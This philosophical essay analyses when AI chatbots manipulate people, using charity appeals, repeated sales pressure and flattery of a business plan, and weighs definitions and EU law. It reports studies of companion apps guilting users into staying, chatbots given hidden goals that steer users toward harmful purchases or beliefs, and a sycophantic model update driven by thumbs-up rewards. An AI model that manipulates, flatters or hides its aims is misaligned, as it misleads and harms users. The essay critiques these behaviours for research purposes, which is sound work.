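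The reply works for the smoker, but it also seems to work for the nervous traveller who stays at home after hearing about three real plane crashes. Crashes do kill people, so her fear is also a response to a reason. Anyone who wants to treat the two cases differently has to add that the traveller's fear, unlike the smoker's, is out of proportion to the danger, which turns the claim about bypassing reason into a claim about faulty mental states.

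### Pity in proportion to what?

By the usual standard, an emotion is fitting when it is as strong as its object is important. For fear, the fitting strength can be calculated at least roughly from the probability and severity of the danger. Smoking is a likely cause of death for a lifelong smoker, and a crash is a very unlikely one for a passenger, so the same degree of fear can be too weak in the smoker and too strong in the passenger.

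There is no such calculation for pity. Strong pity for Leila is surely proportionate to what happened to her. But the donor is deciding how much to give to a fund for thousands of children, and her pity for one child may be a poor guide to that. If proportionate pity must grow with the number of people in need, hardly anyone's pity is proportionate. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* (Dickert, Kleber and colleagues, 2016) describes people who feel strong compassion for a single victim but remain unmoved by catastrophes, and cites findings that willingness to donate often falls as the number of victims rises.

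Psychologists call the preference for particular victims over anonymous ones the identifiable victim effect. It is hard to demonstrate because identifying a victim usually means giving information about them, and donors may be responding to that information. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) therefore determined who the victim was without revealing any personal details, and found that even this increased caring. This is a promising example of a disproportionate response, since whether a victim has already been chosen doesn't affect how much help they need.

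The inconsistency alone is still not enough to tell which of the two responses is wrong. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people who were taught about the discrepancy, or prompted to notice it, gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones, meaning victims known only as a number. The researchers call this effect perverse, but they describe the bias only as inconsistent caring, which leaves open whether correcting it should mean more generosity to the many or less to the one. The chatbot exploited a bias if donors feel too much for Leila, but it partly corrected one if they normally feel too little for everyone else.

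Later experiments cast doubt on the effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the 2007 work and found no support for it. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in its atlas of replications, gives their effect size as 0.000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.003. An effect size of 0 means that identifying the victim explained none of the variation between people. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, replicated a different classic experiment in a preregistered study of 2,003 Americans. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, people were no more willing to contribute for a single identified victim than for a single unidentified one. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference between appeals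 featuring one victim and those featuring many, though it allows that donors with different habits of thought may respond differently.

An emotional appeal can also fail to increase giving. In several experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a picture of a child strengthened people's emotions without raising the amount they were willing to donate. In another, a personal letter from a child's parents produced more emotion than a description of a hospital's work, but made people less willing to donate. Such an appeal could still be manipulative on Noggle's account, which covers attempts, but not under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because the donor's response does not benefit the system.

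The increase from £10 to £50 is therefore an assumption about this donor. The replications give no reason to expect it whenever a charity names a child.

### Who sets the standard

Noggle judges whether an emotion is faulty by the influencer's own ideals. The charity's staff presumably think that a hungry child deserves great pity, so by that standard they are not manipulating anyone, however strong the donor's feelings become. It is less clear whose ideals count if the chatbot chose the story alone and the staff never saw it.

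The political theorist Keith Dowding suggests a stricter condition, though he is describing ideal persuasion in a democracy rather than defining manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his conditions rule out appeals to emotions that the persuader does not share. This rule would allow a fundraiser who wept over Leila's file to tell her story, but not a bored colleague who used the same words. If chatbots have no feelings, the rule excludes every emotional appeal they make, including a warning about smoking. One could instead consider the feelings of the people who deploy the chatbot, but they may have none about a story they haven't read.

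The donor's own judgment is a third candidate, and the only one that a model of the target could plausibly contain. A causal influence diagram of the case would run

story → pity → gift

and a researcher could measure the strength of the pity. The *right* strength is not another fact about the donor that the researcher could measure in the same way. But one could replace it with the amount she would give after calm reflection, *r*, and ask whether the story moved her gift towards that amount or away from it. Since she went from £10 to £50, the story brought her closer if

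|50 − r| < |10 − r|

which holds whenever *r* is more than £30. If she would settle on £40 after thinking it over, the chatbot helped her. If she would settle on £20, it led her astray.

It is hard to decide what counts as calm reflection. She might reflect after reading the fund's accounts or after spending a day at the clinic, and the two could produce very different values of *r*. The modeller has to choose which kind of reflection defines *r*, and that choice sets the model's standard of proportion. The results of Small and colleagues, if they hold up, suggest that thinking analytically about the discrepancy makes people less generous to individuals without making them more generous to anyone else. A modeller who used that kind of thinking to define *r* would be assuming that sympathy for one child is the mistake.

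### Unusual stories and unintended feelings

Small changes to the case change some verdicts but not others. Suppose Leila is the sickest child the charity has treated in ten years, and the fund mostly buys school books. The chatbot says nothing false, but the donor gives more than £10 only because she wrongly believes the story is typical. The chatbot would have told the story whether or not it was typical, so under the behavioural test it does not believe the story is typical, and it has deceived her with true statements. A donor who assumes that charities pick their most moving cases might avoid the false belief by discounting the story, as the judge discounts the prosecutor's report.

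In another version of the case, the story is typical again, but the donor feels far more pity than the charity itself would think appropriate. She can't sleep, and she gives money that she needs for rent. Here it matters whether the chatbot was trying to produce that feeling. It may have chosen the story for its effect. Or she may have asked whom the charity had helped recently, and the chatbot told her about the latest case, just as it would have told someone who felt nothing.

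| Version of the case | Deception (behavioural test) | Noggle, using the charity's ideals | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical story, fitting pity | No | No | No |
| Unusual story that the donor takes as typical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Typical story, excessive pity that the chatbot sought | No | Yes | Yes |
| Typical story, excessive pity that the chatbot did not seek | No | No | Yes |

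The table uses a strict reading of "bypassing reason." On the loose reading, Kenton and colleagues' definition would cover all four versions. The last row follows because the definition requires a benefit rather than an intention, and the chatbot earns more from the donor's distress whether or not it chose the story to cause that distress.

### A chatbot that outraised the professionals

Experiments show that conversational AI can raise money for charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In the last one, 2,888 people had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked with Claude Opus 4.6, some with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and some with an AI about a neutral topic. The firm had raised over £800,000 for the same charity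 between 2016 and 2023. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more.

The researchers had instructed the AI to use concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms in the questionnaire, including emotional activation. The differences were largest for helping participants plan the donation and leading them through a series of small commitments. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Because every AI conversation used the same instruction, the experiment can't show how much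 of the extra money came from facts and how much from emotion.

An earlier experiment did vary the instruction. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave AI models one of eight strategies for getting people to sign a real petition. One used vivid images and appeals to empathy and outrage, another used facts about the issue, and a third used facts about impact, the strategy the donation experiment later adopted. All eight raised the share of people who signed, by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. Facts about the issue changed attitudes most and behaviour least. A combined strategy had the largest effect on behaviour, by a small margin.

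These results make it hard to claim that emotion has a special power to move people when reasons fail. The effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who already supported the cause, much like a donor who arrives intending to give £10. Getting them to act on that support need not involve any faulty mental state. However, the models in the petition study were told not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, so definitions based on concealment could count even the purely factual conversations as manipulation.

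### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The clearest evidence about emotional tactics comes from companion apps, whose chatbots act as a friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges, and collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each of six apps. Across five apps, 37.4 percent of the replies used at least one tactic that the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellbeing, produced no such replies.

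They then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it replied, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", they stayed 42 seconds.

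A chatbot's hint that it has one more thing to say can be true, so it belongs with the charity's story. The hint works by making the user curious, which is reasonable if the chatbot has something useful to add. If it has nothing in particular to add, the curiosity is faulty because it is out of proportion, and the user has probably formed a false belief as well. An auditor who reads only the hint can't tell whether the curiosity is faulty.

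The plea not to leave seems designed to cause guilt, but De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt or enjoyment explained why people stayed, with any of the tactics. Anger helped explain the extra messages, which were often protests, and many people kept replying out of politeness. On Noggle's account, the plea is still manipulative if its designer thought the guilt was unwarranted, because the attempt doesn't have to succeed. The result is less certain under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because the app benefits when a user stays to complain, but anger seems fitting when a chatbot won't accept a goodbye.

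In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The plea made people significantly more inclined to abandon the app, warn others about it and hold the company liable, but the hint, which had kept people longest, did not significantly increase any of these. A developer who relied on complaints to find manipulative messages would therefore remove the plea and keep the hint.

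### What a larger effect can show

A large persuasive effect does not show that an appeal is manipulative or that it is truthful. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political attitudes, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants' belief that their conversation partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

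Comparing versions of an appeal can help show why it raises money. The charity could randomly assign some donors to read Leila's story alone and others to read it with a sentence explaining how typical her case is. If gifts fall when donors learn that her case is rare, part of the money came from a false belief. A third group could get the same facts in a plain table. If the story raises more than the table, the difference comes from how the story presents those facts, perhaps because it moves people more. That result would not show that the feeling was excessive.

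The charity could test whether donors stand by their gifts by letting them change the amounts the next morning, with the story and the fund's accounts both in front of them. If most of the people who gave £50 reduced it to £10, that would be good evidence against the appeal by the donors' own standard. Waiting for the effect to fade would give much weaker evidence, because people forget facts as well as feelings, and a donor who gives nothing later may still be glad she gave the first time. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers when they offered their participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

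## Honest sales talk that presses the buyer

A retailer's chatbot is selling a coffee machine. It tells a customer that it works for the retailer, that its reward depends on sales, and that it will keep asking if she says no, because some people then give in. Everything it says about the machine is true, and so is its warning that the price will rise from £90 to £110 at midnight. When she says no, the chatbot says that this is a pity, mentions the deadline and asks again, and it repeats this until she buys.

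Unlike the charity's story, which worked by changing how the donor felt about the children, the sales talk doesn't change what the customer thinks of the coffee machine. It is worth £80 to her both before the conversation and when she pays £90 for it, so buying leaves her £10 worse off. But she dislikes refusing and would pay £15 to avoid having to do it again, so she buys it.

| | Chatbot accepts her first no | Chatbot keeps asking |
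|---|---|---|
| She buys | 80 − 90 = −10 | 80 − 90 = −10 |
| She refuses | 0 | −15 |

If the chatbot had accepted her first answer, the buyer would have kept her money. Once it kept asking, buying was a smaller loss to her than continuing to refuse, so her choice was rational given the pressure. The deadline didn't affect her decision, because the machine wasn't worth £90 to her, let alone £110.

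More generally, a customer who values the machine at *v* and would pay *p* to avoid refusing again will buy it if

v − 90 > −p

When *p* is 15, this includes everyone who values the machine at more than £75. People who value it at more than £90 would have bought it anyway, so all the extra sales are to people who value it at less than its price. People who value it at less than £75 refuse to buy, and the conversation leaves them £15 worse off.

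### What openness excuses

The customer has no false belief, so the chatbot has not deceived her. By the behavioural test she doesn't even count as believing that the machine is worth its price, since she knows it isn't and buys it anyway. Few people would take "that's a pity" as a report of anyone's feelings, but if the chatbot had said that she had broken its heart, and she had believed this, it would probably have deceived her.

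The chatbot is also not manipulative under definitions that require concealment. It has announced its employer, its aim and its method, which should be open enough even for Carroll and colleagues' strict standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other definitions that also exclude the chatbot. Gregory Whitfield's requires methods that obscure the influencer's intentions and make them deniable, and the chatbot could hardly deny intentions it has stated. Patricia Greenspan sees manipulation as a hybrid of coercion and deception, and the chatbot does not deceive the buyer.

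Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, this sales talk is manipulation. The customer notices the requests and responds by buying, which earns the chatbot its reward. She buys because the chatbot has made refusing unpleasant, much like the patient who agrees to take a drug because refusing would upset the physician.

Carroll and colleagues' sorting rule classifies the influence as coercion, because the customer knows about it and has said no to it, and it succeeds anyway. The chatbot's persistence does not meet Kligman and Culver's test for coercion, which requires an incentive that no rational person could be expected to resist. A rational person with this customer's payoffs would buy, but one who would pay only £5 to avoid another refusal would not. Kligman and Culver presumably have in mind incentives that would move almost anyone, such as a threat of violence, and the chatbot's persistence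 is much weaker than that. The sorting rule classifies it as coercion only because the rule has no category for milder pressure that the target can see.

Because the chatbot was open about what it was doing, the customer can't complain that she didn't know what was happening, but she can still complain that it penalized her for the answer she had already given.

### Whether she made a mistake

The case is harder for Noggle's Mistake Account, which explains pressure in terms of weakness of will. The customer judges that buying is better than refusing again, so she buys. Like the father who calmly decides that a new phone is worth a quiet month, she seems to have made no mistake.

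Noggle's best reply is to question the figure of £15. If we infer it from the fact that she bought the machine, we rule out weakness of will in advance, because any choice looks rational once we count the urge behind it as a cost of resisting. Suppose someone had asked her that morning what she would pay to avoid saying no to a chatbot one more time, and she had said £6. By that calm estimate, refusing would cost her £6 and buying would cost her £10, so she should have refused. She bought because it was a quick and easy way to get relief.

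Repeated requests could plausibly produce such a choice. Michael Cholbi, whose work the encyclopedia entry cites, suggests that people whose resistance to temptation has been worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. He appeals to ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. Psychologists have had trouble replicating that effect, but people can get tired of an argument even if ego depletion isn't real.

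Noggle could also argue that the discomfort itself is excessive. A fourth request from a piece of software arguably deserves mild irritation, not so much distress that the customer would spend £15 to end it. The customer's emotion would then be faulty, and the account already covers faulty emotions.

These replies probably fit many real customers, but not one who also said £15 in the morning and whose dislike of refusing is no stronger than it should be. The account implies that the chatbot didn't manipulate her and only made saying no unpleasant for her. That is consistent, but the chatbot behaves identically towards both kinds of customer and can't tell them apart, so the account gives no single answer to a developer deciding whether to deploy it.

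### If she can close the window

So far the customer has had only two options, but most people who chat with a seller online can also leave. Suppose she can close the window without discomfort or loss. Closing it leaves her at 0, which is better than −10 or −15, so she closes it and there is no sale. Because she can leave this way, the discomfort of refusing puts no pressure on her to buy.

If she stays and buys anyway, the payoffs no longer explain her choice. There are several other possible explanations:

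- The chatbot's questions hold her attention, and leaving doesn't occur to her.
- She wrongly believes that the shop will delete her account if she leaves.
- She knows that she should leave but can't bring herself to do it.
- She feels that it is rude to walk out of a conversation.

If the buyer thinks closing the window is rude, she never had a free exit and is still under pressure. Each of the other explanations involves a mistake. A free exit therefore turns a case that the Mistake Account handles badly into one it handles well. Kenton and colleagues' pressure clause then no longer applies, but their clause on faulty mental states would still cover the misplaced attention and the false belief.

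Many people seem to find it hard to leave a conversation. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments with companion chatbots, users who had already said goodbye often kept replying out of politeness, although they could have closed the app.

### Where pressure begins

Kenton and colleagues set no minimum for how unpleasant refusing must be. Suppose ignoring a single reminder causes 50 pence worth of irritation, and the reminder reaches someone who values the coffee machine at £89.80, which is 20 pence below its price. They buy, because they lose less by buying than by ignoring the reminder, and the reminder counts as manipulation. Requiring that the pressure change the decision wouldn't exclude this case, because the reminder did change it. A minimum of £5 worth of irritation, say, would exclude it, but a seller could stay just below any such figure, and discomfort is hard to measure in money.

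Another part of Kligman and Culver's account offers a more promising boundary. They hold that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer's main intent shifts from convincing the other person in good faith to engineering agreement through pressure. The causal test for intent can be adapted to check whether the chatbot would still send a message if the message could not make refusing any more uncomfortable. A first reminder passes, because it may reach someone who was distracted and wanted the machine. A fourth identical request gives the customer no new information and is useful mainly because it is unpleasant to refuse.

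This boundary also helps classify someone who keeps offering good arguments after hearing that the arguments are unwelcome. The encyclopedia entry describes such a person as going too far but not as manipulating anyone. Their persistence may be just as tiresome as the chatbot's, but unlike the chatbot, they are still trying to convince.

Mentioning a real deadline is usually harmless. The price will rise at midnight whether or not the chatbot mentions it, so the warning doesn't add to the cost of refusing. It also helps a customer who values the machine at £100, since she gains £10 by buying today at £90 and would lose £10 by buying tomorrow at £110. A true warning is less innocent if £90 is the usual price and the retailer raises it only for people who hesitate, because the retailer has then created the cost it warns about.

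Expressions of disappointment are harder to classify. A shop assistant who says "that's a pity" once is being polite. On Cohen's view, it matters how far an influence departs from what people expect, so this remark would be close to harmless. If a chatbot says it after every refusal, that looks like an attempt to make the customer feel responsible for the chatbot's disappointment.

Akbulut and colleagues had to settle such questions for their audit of Gemini 3 Pro, which looked for eight manipulative cues:

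- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
- making people doubt their environment, such as the news or the people around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The definition of false urgency covers pressuring people "by emphasising a limited timeframe" and doesn't require the timeframe to be false. Read literally, it could cover the coffee machine's real deadline. The definition of guilt appeals includes making people feel that they are acting badly by *not* doing something, which could cover the repeated "pity". Nothing on the list covers repeated requests. The study also counts cues in each response separately, so the fourth request looks the same as the first. An auditor could therefore flag the deadline, which didn't influence this customer,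 and miss the repeated requests that did.

The borderline cases were also hard to score. The language model's scores matched experts' labels about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but matched human annotators' judgments only 57 percent of the time on a harder set.

### Misleading and aggressive selling in EU law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 treats misleading and aggressive practices separately. Misleading practices deceive consumers or leave out information they need. Aggressive practices significantly impair consumers' freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. To count as either, a practice must also be likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A seller who openly tells the whole truth, and so misleads no one, can still be using an aggressive practice.

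The coffee machine chatbot is not misleading. It can be aggressive only if it uses coercion, undue influence or harassment. It doesn't coerce anyone. Undue influence requires the seller to exploit a position of power, which a retailer hardly has over someone shopping for a coffee machine, though a lender would have one over a customer who is behind on a loan. Under the directive, courts assessing harassment must consider the timing, location, nature and persistence of what the seller did. One reminder would not significantly impair anyone's freedom of choice, but a long series of requests after a clear refusal might. A button that ended the conversation would help the retailer's defence.

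The legal test also depends on the average consumer. Our customer would pay £15 to avoid another refusal, but if the average person would pay only £2, the same messages are much less likely to be legally aggressive. The directive makes some allowance for groups that a seller could foresee are especially vulnerable.

An annex lists practices that are always unfair. One is falsely claiming that an offer will be available only for a very limited time, so a true deadline doesn't break this rule. Another is explicitly telling consumers that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy, even if that is true. The distinction is sensible because a deadline affects the value of buying now, while the seller's troubles don't affect whether the customer needs a coffee machine. The annex also bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, email or other remote media, but a court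 would have to decide whether that applies to a conversation the customer started. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is unlikely to apply, because a £10 loss is too small to be significant harm.

EU consumers can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. If cancelling takes £3 worth of trouble and the customer has no free exit from the conversation, their best response to the persistent chatbot is to say yes and cancel the next morning. Cancellation figures could also show how the chatbot makes its sales, because customers who bought only to end the conversation have a reason to want their money back afterwards, while those the chatbot convinced will keep the machine. The figures wouldn't separate weak-willed buyers from rational ones, because both would rather have £90 than a machine worth £80 to them.

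### Sellers that hide their motives

The experiments closest to this case gave AI systems a hidden goal. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiments, 3,309 people divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. Some talked to a model that secretly promoted one fund and was told to use manipulative cues. Others talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but was not told to use such cues, and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. The rest read cards that favoured one fund.

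Among people who had initially preferred the other fund, 65 percent switched after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, 62 percent after talking to the model without those instructions, and 35 percent after reading the cards. Participants could then invest a small bonus in their chosen strategy, and 62, 60 and 52 percent did so, respectively. The two versions of the model did not differ significantly on either measure, although the instructions did make people more likely to strengthen an existing preference. People who talked to either version tended to agree that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves, with average ratings of 3.8 out of 5.

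The researchers counted cues only in conversations about public policy. When the model had instructions to manipulate, 30.3 percent of its responses contained a cue, compared with 8.8 percent when it didn't. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change, while maligning others and sowing doubt about the environment were associated with more. Guilt may put people off, or the model may have used it mostly on people who were already resisting, and the correlation is consistent with either explanation.

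In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, some of them about purchases. Each purchase offered one good option and three bad ones: a product that might not exist, one over the shopper's budget, and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed that budget. GPT-4o played either a neutral adviser or one that secretly earned points for steering people to a bad option. About 60 percent of purchase decisions shifted to a bad option with the secretly rewarded adviser, compared with 28 percent (according to the paper's results) or 36 percent (according to its abstract) with the neutral one.

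Giving the secretive adviser a list of established manipulation tactics did not significantly change these shifts. With the list, it seldom used pressure. In the purchase scenarios, it tried to make the user feel good in about 30 percent of its responses, used urgency in 3 percent, and used guilt in 2.4 percent. Most participants described the secretive advisers as helpful.

Neither study included an AI that declared its aim, so they don't show how much of the effect depended on hiding that aim. They also provide little evidence about persistence, because the coffee machine chatbot succeeds without changing anyone's opinion of the product.

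### Whether disclosure removes the effect

A better test of secrecy is to reveal the hidden influence partway through. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an AI for advice while it secretly steered them towards a harmful belief, for example by nudging someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. For about half of them, the interface interrupted after the AI's third reply to warn that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labelled replies that used a manipulative tactic and let users look up the tactic and the hidden aim behind it.

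People without the warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, and people with them moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less. The remaining shift may come from the three replies before the warning or from influence that persisted despite it. Some of this shift may not come from manipulation, since nobody in the experiment talked to an AI without a hidden aim.

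According to the philosopher Alan Strudler, someone is manipulated if a chain of events changes their behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". If we extend this to beliefs, most of the influence in the experiment meets the condition, because most of it disappeared when people learned what was going on. The coffee machine chatbot's influence doesn't meet it, since the customer knows everything and still buys. But Strudler doesn't claim that all manipulation meets this condition, so the chatbot's influence could still be manipulative.

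Disclosure also changed people's opinion of the AI more than their willingness to follow it. The warnings reduced trust in its good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations and the intention to act on its advice by 0.52. People who had the interface offered no resistance in about 40 percent of their messages. They had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment can't show how many would have left once they knew.

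A practical obstacle is that the interface took its labels from the plan the AI wrote before each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels barely agreed with theirs. A seller that announces its tactics would avoid this problem, but the announcement wouldn't correct a false impression, because its customers would have none.

Openness may even add to the pressure. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people could feel *more* pressure to follow advice they distrusted after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest. A plausible reason is that refusing an adviser who has just admitted a stake looks like an accusation. Suppose the coffee machine customer would pay £8 to avoid refusing a chatbot that hasn't mentioned its reward, and £15 to avoid refusing one that has. Buying would lose her £10, so she would refuse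 the first chatbot and buy from the second.

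## Flattery from chatbots

The coffee machine customer never wanted the chatbot to keep asking her to buy. The target of flattery usually enjoys it and may have come for it. Suppose a user has written a business plan for a mobile dog-grooming service, and the plan is mediocre. She shows it to a chatbot that earns reward when users give its replies a thumbs-up. The conversation could go in three ways:

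- She asks what the chatbot thinks of the plan, hoping to hear that it is good. The chatbot replies that the plan is excellent and its costs are realistic, and neither claim is true.
- She asks the same question with the same hope, and the chatbot lists five facts in the plan's favour. All five are true, but five equally important facts count against the plan, and the chatbot leaves them out.
- She says she knows the plan needs work and asks for encouragement to keep going. The chatbot replies that finishing a first draft takes persistence and that she can improve the weak parts.

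She wanted a pleasant reply, and she gets one each time. If an influence couldn't be manipulation when its target wanted it, none of the three replies would be manipulative, not even the lie.

### Five true facts out of ten

Suppose she starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the plan is good. Each fact in its favour doubles the odds, and each fact against it halves them. If she treats the five favourable facts as a fair sample, the odds rise to 32 to 1, which is a probability of 32/33, or about 0.97. All ten facts would have left the probability at 0.5, because the five unfavourable facts cancel the five favourable ones.

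Another user knows that the chatbot finds five favourable facts about every plan. If even bad plans have five good points, she would have received the same reply whether her plan was good or bad, so she learns nothing from it and stays at 0.5.

Most users are probably somewhere in between. Suppose two thirds of the facts about a good plan are favourable, compared with one third of the facts about a bad one, which is why each favourable fact doubles the odds. An impartial chatbot that picked five facts at random would pick five favourable ones for 32 out of 243 good plans and 1 out of 243 bad ones. A flatterer would do so every time. If the user thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the chatbot is a flatterer, her odds after the reply are

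(0.9 × 32/243 + 0.1) to (0.9 × 1/243 + 0.1)

or about 2.1 to 1. Other degrees of suspicion give the following results.

| Chance she gives to flattery | Her probability that the plan is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

A little suspicion has a large effect because five favourable facts in a row are themselves a sign of flattery.

The chatbot makes the same five true statements in every row, so whether they create a false belief depends on how the user thinks the chatbot chose them. A fact-checker would approve every reply, but an auditor could detect the selection by submitting the same plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a rival's, and comparing the facts in the two replies.

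The difference can cost the user money. Suppose the business would take £10,000 of her savings. She would lose all of it if the plan is bad and gain £5,000 if it is good, so investing is worthwhile only if the probability that the plan is good exceeds two thirds. At a probability of 0.5 she would lose £2,500 on average, so she should keep her money. The trusting user invests, and so does the user who is 10 percent suspicious, though her estimate is barely above two thirds.

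### Which replies are manipulative

The false praise deceives a user who trusts it. The chatbot would have praised any plan, so by the behavioural test it doesn't believe this one is good. The one-sided reply deceives her for the same reason, although it contains no lie.

| Reply | Deception (behavioural test) | Carroll and colleagues' sorting rule | Kenton and colleagues, strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
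| False praise, trusting user | Yes | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Five true facts, trusting user | Yes | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Five true facts, user who knows how the chatbot picks them | No | Persuasion, if she assents | Not manipulation |
| Encouragement on request | No | Persuasion | Not manipulation |

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, only the thumbs-up counts as the user's response, because it is what benefits the chatbot. The lost savings don't affect the classification, so if the trusting user invested her £10,000 but didn't rate the reply, the reply would not count as manipulation. The chatbot doesn't intend the investment either, since it would have given the same praise if her money had been certain to stay in the bank.

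Praise can also work without any claim about the plan. Kenton and colleagues' first example of possible manipulation is a system that charms someone into complying through compliments, praise or superficial sympathy. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, charm doesn't seem to involve trickery, and it isn't clear that it gives the target a faulty mental state. Charm also doesn't penalize the target for refusing. If "bypassing reason" is read strictly, the definition therefore seems to miss Kenton and colleagues' own first example. The loose reading covers charm, but it also covers the encouragement that the third user requested.

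Klenk's account has a similar difficulty with the third reply. If the chatbot encourages everyone who asks, whether or not its words reveal a reason to continue, it is manipulative on his view, even though the user requested the encouragement.

### Enjoying praise and agreeing to it

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had made several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

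A small number of users had tried the update before its launch and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' response. In its first statement after the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and called the resulting replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

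The early users evidently enjoyed the replies, but that doesn't mean they had agreed to be flattered, because someone who believes the praise is sincere will also give it a thumbs-up.

Experiments suggest that many people take flattery for an honest assessment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms users' actions, views or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with them, for instance by telling a user who thinks she did wrong that she did what was right for her. Across 11 models, replies affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time on average.

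In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In an exploratory analysis, 50 percent of participants' messages to the other person in the dispute contained an apology or an admission of fault after endorsement, compared with 75 percent after disapproval. The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of these differences may be due to the disapproval rather than the endorsement.

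Participants rated the endorsing replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to return to it. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In a related experiment, the adviser's endorsement had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective.

People who think they are getting a neutral assessment have not agreed to flattery, even if they enjoy it. The user in the first two versions probably wants to hear that her plan is good only if it is good, and neither reply gives her that.

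### What consent to encouragement covers

The third user has consented to encouragement, since she asked the chatbot to cheer her up and knows that it is trying to. Suppose, however, that she made this request on Monday and asks on Friday whether to invest her savings. If the chatbot keeps encouraging her, it is relying on consent she gave for something else. She wanted help to keep working on the plan, but now she needs to know whether the plan is good, so the chatbot should give her all ten facts.

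One could defend a broader kind of consent. She may know that optimism leads her to take bad risks and still want it, because without it she would never start anything. Adults are usually free to make that choice, and it would be hard for her to complain about the chatbot afterwards. But unlike Carroll and colleagues' sorting rule, Noggle's and Barnhill's conditions don't mention consent, so on their accounts the chatbot could still manipulate her with her permission. Her permission would matter only in deciding whether the manipulation was wrong.

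It is also hard to consent to a false belief and then acquire it. If she remembers on Friday that she asked for praise, she should discount it and keep her estimate at 0.5. If the praise still makes her confident, she is probably no longer thinking about the request, and the influence is no longer open. Moods don't raise this problem, because encouragement can cheer people up even when they know why they are getting it.

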